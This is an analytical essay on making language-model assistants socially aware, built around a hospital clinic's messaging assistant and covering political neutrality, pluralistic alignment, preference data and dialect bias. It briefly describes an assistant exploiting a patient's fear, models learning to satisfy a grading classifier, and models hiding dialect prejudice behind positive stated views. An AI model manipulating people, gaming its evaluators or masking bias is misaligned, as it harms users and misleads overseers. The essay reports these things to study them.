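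Theory of mind is the ability to reason about what other people believe, feel or intend. An assistant with this ability could still treat people badly. For example, it could correctly infer that a patient is afraid of losing her place on the waiting list, then use that fear to push her into accepting an inconvenient date. An assistant can also respect a social norm without inferring what anyone thinks, as when it follows a fixed rule never to mention a surgeon's illness.

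Inferring a mental state is also different from acting on that inference. *SimpleToM* (2024) and *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) both address this gap. An assistant might correctly answer that a patient doesn't know the word "arthroplasty" and still use it in its next message to her.

Yang and colleagues doubt that passing a theory-of-mind test shows much about a language model, because the model only has to produce likely words. There is good reason to distrust the tests, since *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which large models such as GPT-4 passed a standard false-belief test but sometimes failed reworded versions. But a model that produces likely words may still use information about people to choose them. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "spider" with "ant" inside Claude, its answer changed, so the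 model was using a concept it had not written down. The experiment didn't test whether models use a reader's beliefs in the same way.

Politeness is only part of what makes a message suitable. The "elective arthroplasty" message is polite, but the patient may not understand it. If she writes that she has chest pain and can't breathe, the reply should bluntly tell her to call an ambulance, because polite hedging could delay her call.

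Social awareness also differs from harmlessness in the usual sense of avoiding abusive or dangerous content. A cheerful appointment reminder sent to a man who died last week would pass most safety filters but still hurt his widow. A fraudster's message can be harmful because it imitates a clinic's manner and anticipates an elderly patient's worries so well.

Whether the fraudster's message counts as socially aware depends on which part of the definition matters more. The message shows a good understanding of social factors, but Yang and colleagues also say that social awareness encourages "appropriate and considerate" interactions, which fraud is not.

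### Whether social awareness needs a moral stance

Yang and colleagues also write that social awareness "does not require us to take a moral stance", which is hard to reconcile with their requirement of consideration. They decline to prescribe which perspectives models should adopt, and expect these to differ between countries and languages.

The claim is plausible for recognising norms. Suppose a patient's son asks the assistant not to give his father a test result, because in their family relatives hear bad news first. A system can recognise both this norm and the competing norm that patients are entitled to their own results, without judging between them. But when the father asks for his result, the assistant has to tell him or withhold it. If it says nothing until a doctor is free, it follows the son's norm until then.

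A similar dispute arose over Delphi, a model that gives moral judgements on everyday situations. Its developers argued in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) that it was descriptive, because it had learned from people's judgements and did not claim to state moral truths. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) replied that a model that generates moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. When people's judgements conflict, a model that gives one verdict has to favour one of them instead of recording both, as a description could.

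The developers' own paper contains evidence for this objection. It acknowledges that common norms can be harmful, and gives the example of smoking indoors, which was once normal in much of the world. It also cites research showing that people are more likely to say an action should be avoided if they believe most people avoid it. Telling users what most people think can therefore change the users' own views of what is right.

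The objection is stronger for the clinic's assistant than for a system that only analyses text, because the assistant acts on norms every time it writes. Yang and colleagues also favour some values, since they want technologies to reflect diverse viewpoints instead of the dominant ones. Their claim holds only in the sense that the definition leaves the choice of norms to someone else. If the clinic doesn't choose them, its assistant will follow the norms that the developer and the raters built in during training.

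### The argument that political neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no system can fully achieve it. If so, a clinic cannot fully avoid the choice of whose norms to follow by having its assistant favour nobody. This matters because Fisher's experiments found that conversations with partisan models can influence people's opinions. The paper gives four theoretical reasons why no reply can be neutral when, for example, a patient asks whether the government is to blame for the waiting list.

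Every reply reflects a position, because even a commitment to neutrality affirms values such as tolerance and civility. Neutrality therefore has a moral basis, but people who accept that basis could still treat the parties to a dispute alike. In discussing alternative views, Fisher and colleagues similarly concede that "neutrality of justification" may be possible for people who accept values such as tolerance. This kind of neutrality requires only that political principles not rest on the superiority of one idea of the good life.

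Taking a middle position on a political question is not neutral, because moderate views are political views too. If an assistant blames the government for half of a delay, it disagrees both with people who blame the government entirely and with people who do not blame it at all. The assistant could instead describe the possible causes without assigning shares of blame.

If the assistant refuses to answer, whichever explanation already dominates keeps its advantage. The effect depends on how many people use the system, so it is very small for one clinic's assistant but could be much larger for a chatbot that millions of people consult.

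Nobody can fully verify that a reply is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hard to establish. But a reply could be neutral even if nobody could prove it.

Fisher and colleagues add two technical reasons. Models learn from biased text and biased raters, and because they choose tokens at random, a model that is neutral on average can still give a biased reply on a particular occasion. Evidence for bias in the training text has since grown. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how predictable ten models found political texts in 37 languages. They used perplexity,

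$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right)$$

which is 4 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.25, and 5 if it gives every token a probability of 0.2. Texts from far-right and nationalist parties had higher perplexity than texts from social-democratic ones. The scores of models before and after instruction training were highly correlated, which suggests that the difference comes mostly from pre-training. Whether it is unfair is less clear. Lerner and Yvon assume that a fair model would find all parties' texts equally probable, but a party's texts may also be less predictable because of their style.

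These technical reasons describe current difficulties, and Fisher and colleagues call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research problem. Their argument shows that no reply is neutral by every reasonable standard, but it doesn't rule out a reply that meets a specific standard stated in advance. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), for example, judges encyclopedia articles by eight conditions, such as presenting significant viewpoints in proportion and separating facts from opinions.

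They also question whether neutrality is always desirable. It respects people's freedom to make up their own minds, but many users prefer a system that shares their views, companies have free speech rights, and covering every viewpoint could bring in unreliable information.

### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues therefore propose eight approximations. Four are for a single response, three for a whole system and one for all the systems in use. The table shows how each would apply to the patient's question about the government.

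| Level | Approximation | What the patient gets | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Refusal | "I can't discuss that." | May withhold something she needs to know |
| Response | Avoidance | The average waiting time at the clinic | Doesn't answer her, and may seem to endorse the figure |
| Response | Reasonable pluralism | The main explanations for the delays | Long, and may make weak views look as credible as strong ones |
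| Response | Output transparency | One opinion, with a label stating its political leaning | The opinion can still sway her |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The answer every other patient gets | Can be biased in the same way for everyone |
| System | Reflective neutrality | An answer that matches her own politics | Reinforces what she already believes |
| System | System transparency | A published account of the assistant's leanings | Disclosing a bias doesn't remove it |
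| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | A choice of assistants with different leanings | Contradictory answers, and she must know how each one leans |

Each approximation is rated on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's freedom to get the information they choose. None satisfies all five, but uniform neutrality comes closest, failing only on user agency. That makes it a sensible default for a clinic whose patients want information about their care.

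Raz, the philosopher they quote, says that neutrality can be a matter of degree, but the kinds of neutrality in the table are hard to place on a single scale. Uniform neutrality requires $M(x\mid K)\approx M(x\mid L)$, meaning that system $M$ gives roughly the same answer to question $x$ whether it knows $K$ or $L$ about the user. Reflective neutrality requires different answers for users with different politics. Moving towards one means moving away from the other, so a clinic has to decide which kind it wants before it can judge how neutral its assistant is.

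Fisher and colleagues suggest a political "nutrition label" to make systems more transparent. The label would break down a system's leanings by dimension, such as economic and social issues, with separate versions for different countries.

### How neutral current models are

Fisher and colleagues also tested four models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek's R1 and Llama 3.3, all now outdated. They decided in advance that the models should answer questions about voting and universal rights directly, refuse harmful questions, and respond to matters of opinion by either presenting several views or labeling their own leaning.

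GPT-4o came closest. It answered 88.6 per cent of the voting questions directly, refused all 30 harmful questions and gave several views on 99.3 per cent of the opinion questions. Llama failed to refuse 30 per cent of the harmful questions, and R1 83 per cent. On the opinion questions, Llama took a side without labelling it 8.1 per cent of the time, and R1 20.8 per cent.

These results are weak evidence of neutrality. GPT-4o classified all the replies, including its own, and a human check of 15 replies per dataset found only 75 per cent agreement. The classification also covers only the form of a reply, so it can miss a reply that lists several views but makes one sound far better than the rest. Claude gave several views on 68.8 per cent of the questions about universal rights, and the researchers counted this against it. Their test of neutrality therefore assumes that universal rights need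 no balancing, which is a moral position, even if many people would agree with it.

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked people on opposing sides of American politics whether they approved of models' replies. By default, GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal. Grok's replies fell well below the best available combinations of approval, so other replies could have won more approval from one side without losing any from the other. Replies written for balance lost less than 10 per cent of the approval that one-sided replies won, although average approval on each side rarely exceeded 0.70. *PoliticsBench* (2026), which used role-play, also found that seven of eight models leaned left, while Grok's slight lean to the right was not statistically significant.

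Developers can measure balanced approval. However, people on both sides might approve equally of a vague or mistaken reply, so this measure can't replace a check for accuracy.

### Three readings of pluralism

Patients disagree about more than politics. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways for a model to serve people with different values. Suppose the patient asks whether to go ahead with her knee replacement or try more physiotherapy first, and that 60 per cent of well-informed patients like her would choose surgery, 30 per cent physiotherapy and 10 per cent neither.

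Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a society considers acceptable. The model presents every reasonable answer $y$ to a question $x$:

$$W(x)=\{y : (x,y)\in\mathcal{R}\}$$

An answer belongs to the reasonable set $\mathcal{R}$ if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a large part of the population would agree with it. The assistant would explain all three options and the reasons for each. It would not do this for the date of her operation, which has one correct answer.

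Under steerable pluralism, the model replies from a stated perspective $a$, giving the reply $M(x,a)$. If the patient has said she wants to avoid the risks of surgery, the assistant would argue for physiotherapy. A clinic can also set the perspective. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats differences between organisations' policies as a case of steerable pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) includes personalisation under the term too.

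Under distributional pluralism, the model is as likely to give each answer as a chosen population is. Out of 100 patients who asked, the assistant would recommend surgery to about 60, physiotherapy to about 30 and neither to about 10. Each patient's advice would depend on chance, which is unacceptable for a clinic. Sorensen and colleagues make a similar point about customer support. Distributional pluralism is more useful for simulating people, for instance if the clinic wants to test a letter on 1,000 artificial patients before sending it to real ones.

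The three readings can conflict. For example, an option that 10 per cent of patients prefer would appear in every Overton reply but in only a tenth of the distributional replies.

Sorensen and colleagues also found that training models to be helpful assistants tends to make their answers match a population's less closely. They compared models' answers with survey responses using the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. After this training, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for Llama 2 13B and American respondents, and from 0.33 to 0.51 for Gemma 7B and Japanese respondents. Although the models are old and the questions were multiple-choice, the result is still a reason to check simulated patients against real ones. It matters less for the clinic's messages, where consistent answers are usually an advantage.

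For the other two readings, a prompt may be enough to start with. *VITAL* (2025) tested pluralism on health questions and found that ordinary prompting covered more of the relevant values than a method designed for pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) has since trained a small model to present several views directly.

### Who chooses the norms

Steerable pluralism helps with the case of Lan Nguyen. A simply worded message respects her preference if she asked for plain wording, but relies on a stereotype if the assistant guessed that preference from her name. Yang and colleagues suggest that stereotypes, though crude and potentially harmful, can serve as a starting point that a system corrects through interaction. That is risky for a clinic, because many patients receive a single message and never reply. The clinic could avoid guessing by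 asking every patient once how they want their messages written.

Under Overton pluralism, the clinic has to decide which answers are reasonable. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) asks what counts as reasonable and for whom, and proposes organising answers by people's roles instead of their opinions. In the example of the delayed operation, a clinician might care most about safety, an administrator about filling the operating theatre, and a patient advocate about lost wages. Organising answers by role brings in concerns that a list of opinions might miss, but someone still has to choose the roles.

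*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) proposes a minimum standard, which it treats as objective, and would allow pluralism only above it, for legitimate trade-offs between values. For a clinic, the minimum could include giving patients accurate information about their treatment, while the tone of a message could vary. People can disagree about the minimum itself, as in the case of the son who wants to keep a test result from his father.

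*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes between varying a system's outputs and sharing authority over how it works, including its categories, its evaluation and any appeals. Patients might be able to choose between a formal and a friendly tone but have no say in which tones the clinic offers and no way to contest a message. They would have some of that authority if a panel of patients could change the clinic's rules on how the assistant addresses people or what it may tell relatives.

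## How models are made socially aware, and how well it works

Once a clinic has decided whose norms its assistant should follow, developers can build those norms into the model through the training data, the training method or written principles, and a deployer can describe the reader in the prompt. Much of the early work dealt with how to reply well when a user says something rude, dangerous or unethical, which is only a narrow part of social awareness.

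### Conversations labelled with norms

*ProsocialDialog* (2022) is a collection of conversations for training chatbots to respond to problematic remarks. The replies give constructive feedback based on a rule of thumb, a short social norm that fits the situation. In one example, a man plans to keep twenty dollars that a shop clerk gave him by mistake, and the rule is "It's good to be honest." The rules are separate from the replies because norms differ between cultures and change over time. This separation is meant to let someone give a trained model a new rule and get replies that follow it. For example, a clinic might add a rule about what the assistant may tell relatives.

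Training a model on conversations about obvious wrongdoing may not prepare it for ordinary ones. In *Improving Dialog Safety using Socially Aware Contrastive Learning*, Das and Srihari (2024) fine-tuned four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on *ProsocialDialog* and then on a set of everyday conversations about feelings. They sampled 500 replies per model in each setting and used a classifier to sort them into casual replies and four levels of concern, the highest being "needs intervention". The classifier still assigned a level of concern to a considerable share of the replies to everyday remarks. Some models had overgeneralised from the problematic conversations and reacted badly to harmless ones.

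Everyday conversations don't include rules of thumb, so Das and Srihari trained another model to write them. In one conversation, a speaker said that a driver next to them on the way to work had opened the door and vomited. The model produced the rule "It's wrong to throw up in a car." The driver was probably ill, so a reply that followed this rule would be unkind. A clinic that generated its norms automatically would need someone to read them before using them.

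### Training on better and worse replies

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model only replies to imitate. Das and Srihari also showed it replies to avoid. For each conversation they collected candidates from a second model, trained to write antisocial replies, and from the model they were training. In the final stage they added replies taken from other conversations. Each candidate $C$ gets a score:

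$$o'(C,y)=o(C,y)\times\frac{e^{l_s}}{e^{l_s}+e^{l_u}}$$

Here $o(C,y)$ measures how much wording the candidate shares with a reference reply $y$. The fraction is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the candidate is socially acceptable, computed from the classifier's raw scores $l_s$ for "social" and $l_u$ for "unsocial". A candidate with an overlap of 0.2 and a probability of 0.9 scores 0.18, so it ranks above one with an overlap of 0.4 and a probability of 0.3, which scores 0.12.

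The training then compares candidates in pairs. The model represents the conversation $H$, the better candidate $C_+$ and the worse one $C_-$ as lists of numbers $z$, and the loss for the pair is

$$\max\bigl(0,\ \cos(z_H,z_{C_-})-\cos(z_H,z_{C_+})+\tau\bigr)$$

The cosine measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Suppose the margin $\tau$ is 0.1, the better candidate has a cosine of 0.60 with the conversation, and the worse one has 0.55. The loss is then 0.05, and it reaches zero once the better candidate leads by at least 0.1. The total loss is the sum of the losses for all pairs plus the usual loss for predicting the reference reply.

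The score multiplies its two parts, so a considerate reply ranks near the bottom if it shares almost no wording with the reference, even though there are many good ways to comfort someone.

The trained model also uses the classifier when it writes. It produces several likely replies and picks the one that maximises

$$\alpha\,P(\text{social})\cos(z_H,z_C)+(1-\alpha)\prod_t p(x_t\mid x_{<t},H)$$

with $\alpha$ at 0.4. As printed, the second term hardly matters. A reply of 15 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each has a total probability of about 0.00003, while the first term can easily reach 0.2. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on the classifier and the cosine, and fluency comes from having only likely replies to choose from.

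Das and Srihari used T5, a model with only 220 million parameters. The table shows the percentage of its replies to everyday conversations that the classifier flagged. The last column is the total for the four levels of concern. Contrastive decoding, like DExperts, lowers the probability of tokens that are likely under a worse model.

| Method | Needs intervention | Any level of concern |
|---|---|---|
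| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.5 | 34.9 |
| DExperts | 2.6 | 32.4 |
| Contrastive decoding | 1.8 | 30.6 |
| Socially aware contrastive loss | 0.9 | 13.7 |

The two decoding methods removed most of the worst replies but left the total almost unchanged, while the new method reduced both. However, the classifier that graded the replies was trained on the same *ProsocialDialog* labels as the one that ranked candidates during training and picked the final reply, so part of the improvement may come from learning to score well on the classifier. The classifier is also imperfect, since its chance-corrected agreement with a person ranged from only 0.48 to 0.67 in a check of 100 replies per model.

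The antisocial examples seem to matter more than the exact form of the loss. When Das and Srihari trained a model without them, a classifier flagged 4.9 per cent of its replies as needing intervention. The figure was only 1.7 per cent for a second version, which used a standard contrastive loss and skipped the first stage of training. The changes in this second version had a larger effect on people's ratings than on the classifier's results. People preferred the full model to Prost, a chatbot more than ten times its size, in 30 per cent of comparisons and preferred Prost in 23.2 per cent. When Prost was compared with the second version, they preferred Prost in 54.2 per cent of comparisons and the second version in 20.4 per cent.

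The results were much worse on problematic remarks, where the new model's replies still needed intervention 22.8 per cent of the time. Giving the model the correct rule of thumb lowered this only to 21.2 per cent. The experiment didn't include rules missing from the training data, but its results give little reason to expect a small model to change its behaviour much when a clinic gives it a new norm.

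Das and Srihari also compared their small model with GPT-4, which had no special training for the task. Overall, people preferred GPT-4 in 45.9 per cent of comparisons and the small model in 24.3 per cent. GPT-4 led by 78.7 to 8.3 per cent on respect, but only by 33.6 to 28.9 per cent on prosociality, the quality the small model was trained for. A deployer would now start from a general chat model, whose manner comes mostly from preference training.

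### Who gave the preferences

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a broad survey published in May 2026 by Ziems, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford, traces where the comparisons used in preference training come from. Peking University hired 28 internal annotators for one widely used dataset, and Anthropic trained a small group of contractors for another. More than 13,000 volunteers contributed to OpenAssistant Conversations, but its annotators were still not representative, as 89.1 per cent identified as male and their median age was 26.

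Some newer datasets draw on a wider range of people. According to Ziems and colleagues, Oxford's PRISM dataset includes crowdworkers from 33 underrepresented countries, and Meta's Community Alignment dataset has 15,000 participants from five countries. PRISM also labels judgements by who made them, so developers can see disagreements that an average would hide.

Suppose 70 per cent of older patients prefer a formal message to a friendly one, and 70 per cent of younger patients prefer the friendly one. If older patients supply 90 per cent of the comparisons, the formal message wins 66 per cent of them. Under the usual formula, a single reward model then scores the formal message higher for everyone, by $\log(0.66/0.34)$, or about 0.66 points. If the developer records patients' ages, they can fit a separate reward model for each group. The model for older patients then scores the formal message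 0.85 points higher, and the model for younger patients scores the friendly message higher by the same amount.

This is fairer to the younger group as a whole, but three in ten patients in each group would still get the tone they like less. A reward model for each person would avoid that, but Ziems and colleagues note that such models need a lot of data about each user and can overfit to it. A patient who gets two messages a year will never supply enough data.

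Recruiting more widely also has limits. Crowdwork platforms cover only part of the world, and many communities, particularly indigenous groups, do not want developers to collect their opinions for training. Developers would have to ignore these communities' refusal to build a dataset that included everyone.

### Written principles

Developers can also write down how the model should behave and use the text in training. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model judges its own answers against written principles and rewrites the answers. A model's judgements then replace much of the human feedback. Ziems and colleagues point out that this moves decisions from many annotators to the few people who write the principles. They say the original principles came from Western liberal-democratic sources, such as the United Nations' declaration of human rights, and might not represent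 other ethical traditions.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* is now much longer and explains its reasons. Anthropic generally prefers judgement to rules for fitting an answer to its setting, because rules fail to anticipate every situation. For example, it fears that if Claude had to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turned emotional, even when that didn't help the person, Claude might generalise and become a model that cares more about protecting itself than about the person. Anthropic wants Claude to give people real information suited to their situation, instead of advice made overly cautious by fear of liability, and to treat them as adults who can decide what is good for them.

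Anthropic acknowledges that judgement is less predictable than rules and harder to evaluate, and it favours firm rules where mistakes would be severe. In a clinic, a model should likewise have a firm rule to tell anyone with chest pain to call an ambulance, but it can use judgement in wording an apology for a rescheduled operation, depending on the news and the reader.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the model. Its chain of command governs how the model should reconcile conflicting instructions, and normally puts the deployer's above the user's. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an update on 18 August 2026 clarified what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers and how assistants should handle false premises. The guidance on teenagers fits the answer to the receiver, one of Hovy and Yang's seven social factors.

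A written principle doesn't guarantee the behaviour, and Anthropic says that Claude may not always live up to its constitution. OpenAI has measured how often its models comply with the Model Spec, including the parts on personality and tone:

| Model | Overall compliance (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72 |
| o3 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87 |

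The improvement since GPT-4o is large but not steady, because GPT-5.4 Thinking scored slightly below GPT-5 Thinking. The figures do not isolate the effect of the written guidance, as the models differ in many other ways. The overall rate is also a weak measure of tone, and a developer's test of compliance with its own document does not measure whether readers find the answers suitable.

### Describing the reader in the prompt

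A deployer can also use the prompt to tell the model who the reader is. The obvious way is to state a demographic group, as in "The patient is a 70-year-old Vietnamese woman." Ziems and colleagues cite evidence that this can bring a model's answers closer to a group's opinions, but also that the choice of model sometimes matters more than the description. Models asked to adopt or address an identity also tend to use stereotypes. Stating Lan Nguyen's background could therefore cause the problem the clinic wants to avoid. The prompt could instead say "She prefers short sentences and has no medical training," so that the model doesn't have to infer this from her identity.

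Another common technique is to translate the user's message into English, have the model do the task in English, and translate the answer back if needed. This often improves performance because most models are best at English, but Ziems and colleagues warn that it can lose cultural nuance. Vietnamese speakers, for instance, choose words for "you" and "I" according to age and relationship. The English "you" drops that information, so the program has to guess it when translating the answer back into Vietnamese.

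Asking the model to reason first isn't a reliable remedy either. In a 2023 study that Ziems and colleagues cite, telling models to think step by step increased biased responses by 8.8 per cent and toxic ones by 19.4 per cent. Current reasoning models are trained differently from those older models and may not behave the same way, so a clinic has reason to test its own prompt.

The most complete example in the survey is GPTCoach, an assistant that encourages people to exercise. Its designers first interviewed health experts, who said that a good coach stays "in the passenger seat" and helps clients find their own goals instead of giving unsolicited advice. Chat assistants usually do nearly the opposite. The designers changed this behaviour without any training, using a chain of prompts that each handled part of the conversation. Experts who coded the transcripts found that more than 93 per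 cent of the assistant's conversational moves were either consistent with the coaching method or neutral, but they also identified important gaps compared with skilled human coaches.

The designers then built the coach into an app called Bloom and tested it for four weeks with 54 people, some of whom used a version without a language model. People with the coach used the app five times as much. They enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves after missing a goal, but on average they were about as active as the others. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on activity. It does show that people can like how an assistant talks, and say it changed their attitudes, without a measurable change in what the assistant was meant to improve.

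### Simulated conversations

Trials with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often have models talk to each other. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built the best-known test of this kind, *SOTOPIA*. Two characters talk through a scenario, each with a private goal and sometimes a secret. In a clinic version, a scheduler might have to fill a slot on Friday, while the patient wants a later date but doesn't want to say that she can't afford time off work.

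A judge then rates each character on seven scales. The scales for reaching the goal, being believable and gaining knowledge run from 0 to 10. Those for effects on the relationship and on material benefits run from −5 to 5. Those for keeping secrets and following social rules run from −10 to 0, so a character can only lose points on them. Separate scales matter because a scheduler who bullied the patient into taking Friday would score high on the goal and low on the relationship.

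On the hardest scenarios, GPT-4 was significantly worse than people at achieving its goals. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) later trained a model with a reward for each thing it said, based on its effect on the goal, the relationship and knowledge. The paper reported average goal scores of 8.31 over all scenarios and 7.17 on the hard ones.

These scores should be treated with caution because the judge is usually a language model. *SOTOPIA-π* (2024), an earlier attempt to train models in this setting, found that such judges overestimated the trained models. Ziems and colleagues list more general faults in model judges, including favoring their own output and applying the criteria inconsistently. A model trained on one judge's scores can also learn that judge's weaknesses, just as a model trained with the *ProsocialDialog* classifier can learn the classifier's.

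The simulation can also be too easy. *Is This the Real Life? Is This Just Fantasy?* (2024) compared conversations in which one model wrote both sides, knowing both characters' goals, with conversations in which each side knew only its own goal. Models did better in the first setting. If a clinic tested its assistant on dialogues written by a single model, the simulated patient would tend to mention what the assistant needed to know, which real patients often don't.

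### Tests of cultural norms

Other tests use direct questions about norms. In *NormAd* (2024), models read about 2,600 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries and judge whether a character's behaviour is acceptable there. Some versions of a story name only the country, while others also state the relevant norm. Even with the norm stated, the best models answered less than 82 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with more than 95 per cent for people. The models also adapted better to English-speaking cultures than to those of the Global South.

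All of those models are now outdated, so their scores don't indicate how current ones would do. The failure with the norm stated is more interesting than the failure without it, because missing knowledge cannot explain it and applying a norm to a case is a separate skill from knowing it. Similarly, Das and Srihari found that giving a model the right rule of thumb barely improved its replies.

A perfect score would not be enough for a clinic either. The test has one correct answer per story and country, but people in the same country disagree about manners, and patients from immigrant families may follow several sets of norms, or none strictly. An assistant that applied Vietnamese etiquette to every patient named Nguyen would pass the test while stereotyping those patients.

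### Multiple choice and conversation

Many tests of social knowledge are multiple-choice, which can make a model look more skilled than it would be in conversation. Lucky guesses raise its score. A model that can answer 60 out of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options will get about 70 right. The options also make the task easier. If a patient writes "I suppose Friday will have to do" and the options are pleased, reluctant, confused and angry, the model only has to pick the best fit. In conversation, it has to recognize the reluctance without being prompted, decide whether to mention it, and find suitable words.

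Mistakes also accumulate over a conversation. If a model handles each message well 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets through ten messages without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time.

*CulturalBench* (2024) tests how answer options affect scores by asking the same cultural questions in two ways. In the easier version, the model picks one of four answers. In the harder one, it judges each answer true or false and must get all four right. GPT-4o, the best model on the harder version, scored 61.5 per cent, 27.3 points below its score on the easier one, while people scored about 92. Guessing alone cannot explain the drop, because random guessing would score 25 per cent on the easier version and 6.25 on the harder one, a difference of less than 19 points. GPT-4o often seems to have recognised the most plausible answer without knowing whether each one was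 true. Because the harder version is still an exam, this is evidence about the effect of question format, not about how models behave in conversation.

Yang and colleagues cite 2022 research that suggests an explanation: models represented social factors internally but did not seem to actively use them. A multiple-choice question prompts the model to use that information, while an ordinary request may not. *SimpleToM* and later work on the gap between inferring a mental state and acting on it are consistent with this explanation.

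There is less evidence that compares exams directly with live conversation. Ziems and colleagues report a 2025 study of audio models in which none of 20 existing datasets correlated strongly with how well the models did in interaction. The tests were therefore poor at predicting which model people would find better, but a weak correlation doesn't mean that the scores were too high. An exam can also understate ability, because a model that would write a tactful reply might pick the wrong answer on a multiple-choice test. GPTCoach shows that a model can behave well in open conversation when its designers have worked out what good behaviour is.

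Yang and colleagues conclude that evaluation must become interactive. Ziems and colleagues agree, and recommend tests in which a person and a model work together and are scored on their joint result. Diyi Yang is an author of both papers, so they are not independent. For a clinic, the joint result could be the share of patients who know their new appointment date after an exchange with the assistant, without having phoned reception.

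### Dialect

It is hard to test whether a model is fair to people who write in different dialects by asking it for its opinions. *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) showed why by studying African American English, a variety with its own regular grammar. In "My knee be hurting", for example, "be" means that the pain is habitual, which a clinic would want to know.

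Their method, matched guise probing, gives a model the same kind of text in African American English and in standard American English, and asks what the person who wrote it is like. It never mentions race. For each adjective $x$, they average over $n$ pairs of texts:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(x\mid a_i)}{P(x\mid s_i)}$$

Here $a_i$ is a text in African American English and $s_i$ its counterpart in standard English. If the model gives "lazy" a probability of 0.006 after $a_i$ and 0.002 after $s_i$, that pair contributes $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A positive average means the model associates the adjective more with African American English.

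The adjectives that models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 associated with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that researchers had recorded in experiments with people. When asked openly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive answers. The prejudice also affected their decisions in hypothetical trials. When the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of speakers of African American English and 62.1 per cent of speakers of standard English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second.

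Preference training made the models' open statements about African Americans more positive but left the associations with the dialect in place, which widened the gap between the two. We would expect this if raters penalised openly racist answers but rarely saw pairs of answers to the same request in two dialects. If a clinic asked its assistant whether it treats all patients equally, the answer would reflect this training and would not show how the assistant actually treats them.

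*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) later found a similar prejudice, with negative associations and biased decisions in every model tested. Unlike in the American study, openly labelling someone as a dialect speaker produced stronger bias than dialect text alone. Raters may have learned to penalise open racism but not open contempt for a regional accent, although the German study did not test this explanation.

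Ziems and colleagues review evidence that models, besides showing prejudice against dialect speakers, also perform worse for them at translation, question answering and conversation. They attribute part of this gap to how developers clean the training text. A common filter keeps pages that a small model trained on Wikipedia can predict well, which favours neutral, semi-formal standard English and removes much writing in minority dialects. Classifiers that remove toxic text also have racial and linguistic biases. Larger models may not close the gap. In a 2025 study that the survey cites, increasing model size without adding data widened the performance gap between some varieties of English.

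A clinic can check its own assistant with the same kind of comparison that showed the effect of Lan Nguyen's name. Staff can write patient questions in standard English, ask speakers of a local dialect to reword them, and compare the assistant's replies to both versions for accuracy, reading level and the appointments offered. The speakers should do the rewording, because a model that imitates the dialect may produce a caricature. They should also read the replies, since they are best able to notice when the assistant has misunderstood them or talked down to them.

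## The argument that the three goals need one another

Suppose the clinic's comparison shows that patients who write in dialect get vaguer replies than patients who ask the same question in standard English. Seeing that this is unfair takes social awareness, finding the cause takes interpretability, and fixing the replies without spoiling them takes control. Cases like this suggest that a deployer should pursue the three goals together. The argument has four premises:

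1. Control needs social awareness, because an instruction such as "be warm" has no fixed meaning across audiences.
2. Social awareness needs control, because a model may represent a social fact and not act on it.
3. Both need interpretability, because a suitable output may rest on a stereotype.
4. Deployers answer for all three.

Even if all four are true, none is a reason to think that interpretability needs the other two goals. A researcher can trace how a model works out the number of legs on a spider without considering tone or patients. Explaining a message to a patient does take social awareness, because an explanation is useful only if she can follow it. But the person or program that explains the message need not be the model that wrote it.

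### Whether control needs social awareness

To control warmth, a method needs a way to score it, and the scores come from particular people. Suppose a clinic's patients rate the message "Hi Margaret, so sorry, we've had to move your op!" for warmth on a scale from 0 to 1. Younger patients give it 0.8 on average, while older ones find it flippant and give it 0.4. A scorer trained equally on both groups gives it 0.6. If the clinic asked for 0.6, control looks perfect, but the message misses the target by 0.2 for both groups.

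Splitting patients by age would not remove the problem. *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (Sorensen, 2025) stresses that preferences vary within individuals as well as between individuals, groups and societies. The same patient may like a chatty reminder about a check-up and want a serious letter about a tumour. People also disagree about ordinary answers. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators chose between two answers to the same question about a document, and their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.47.

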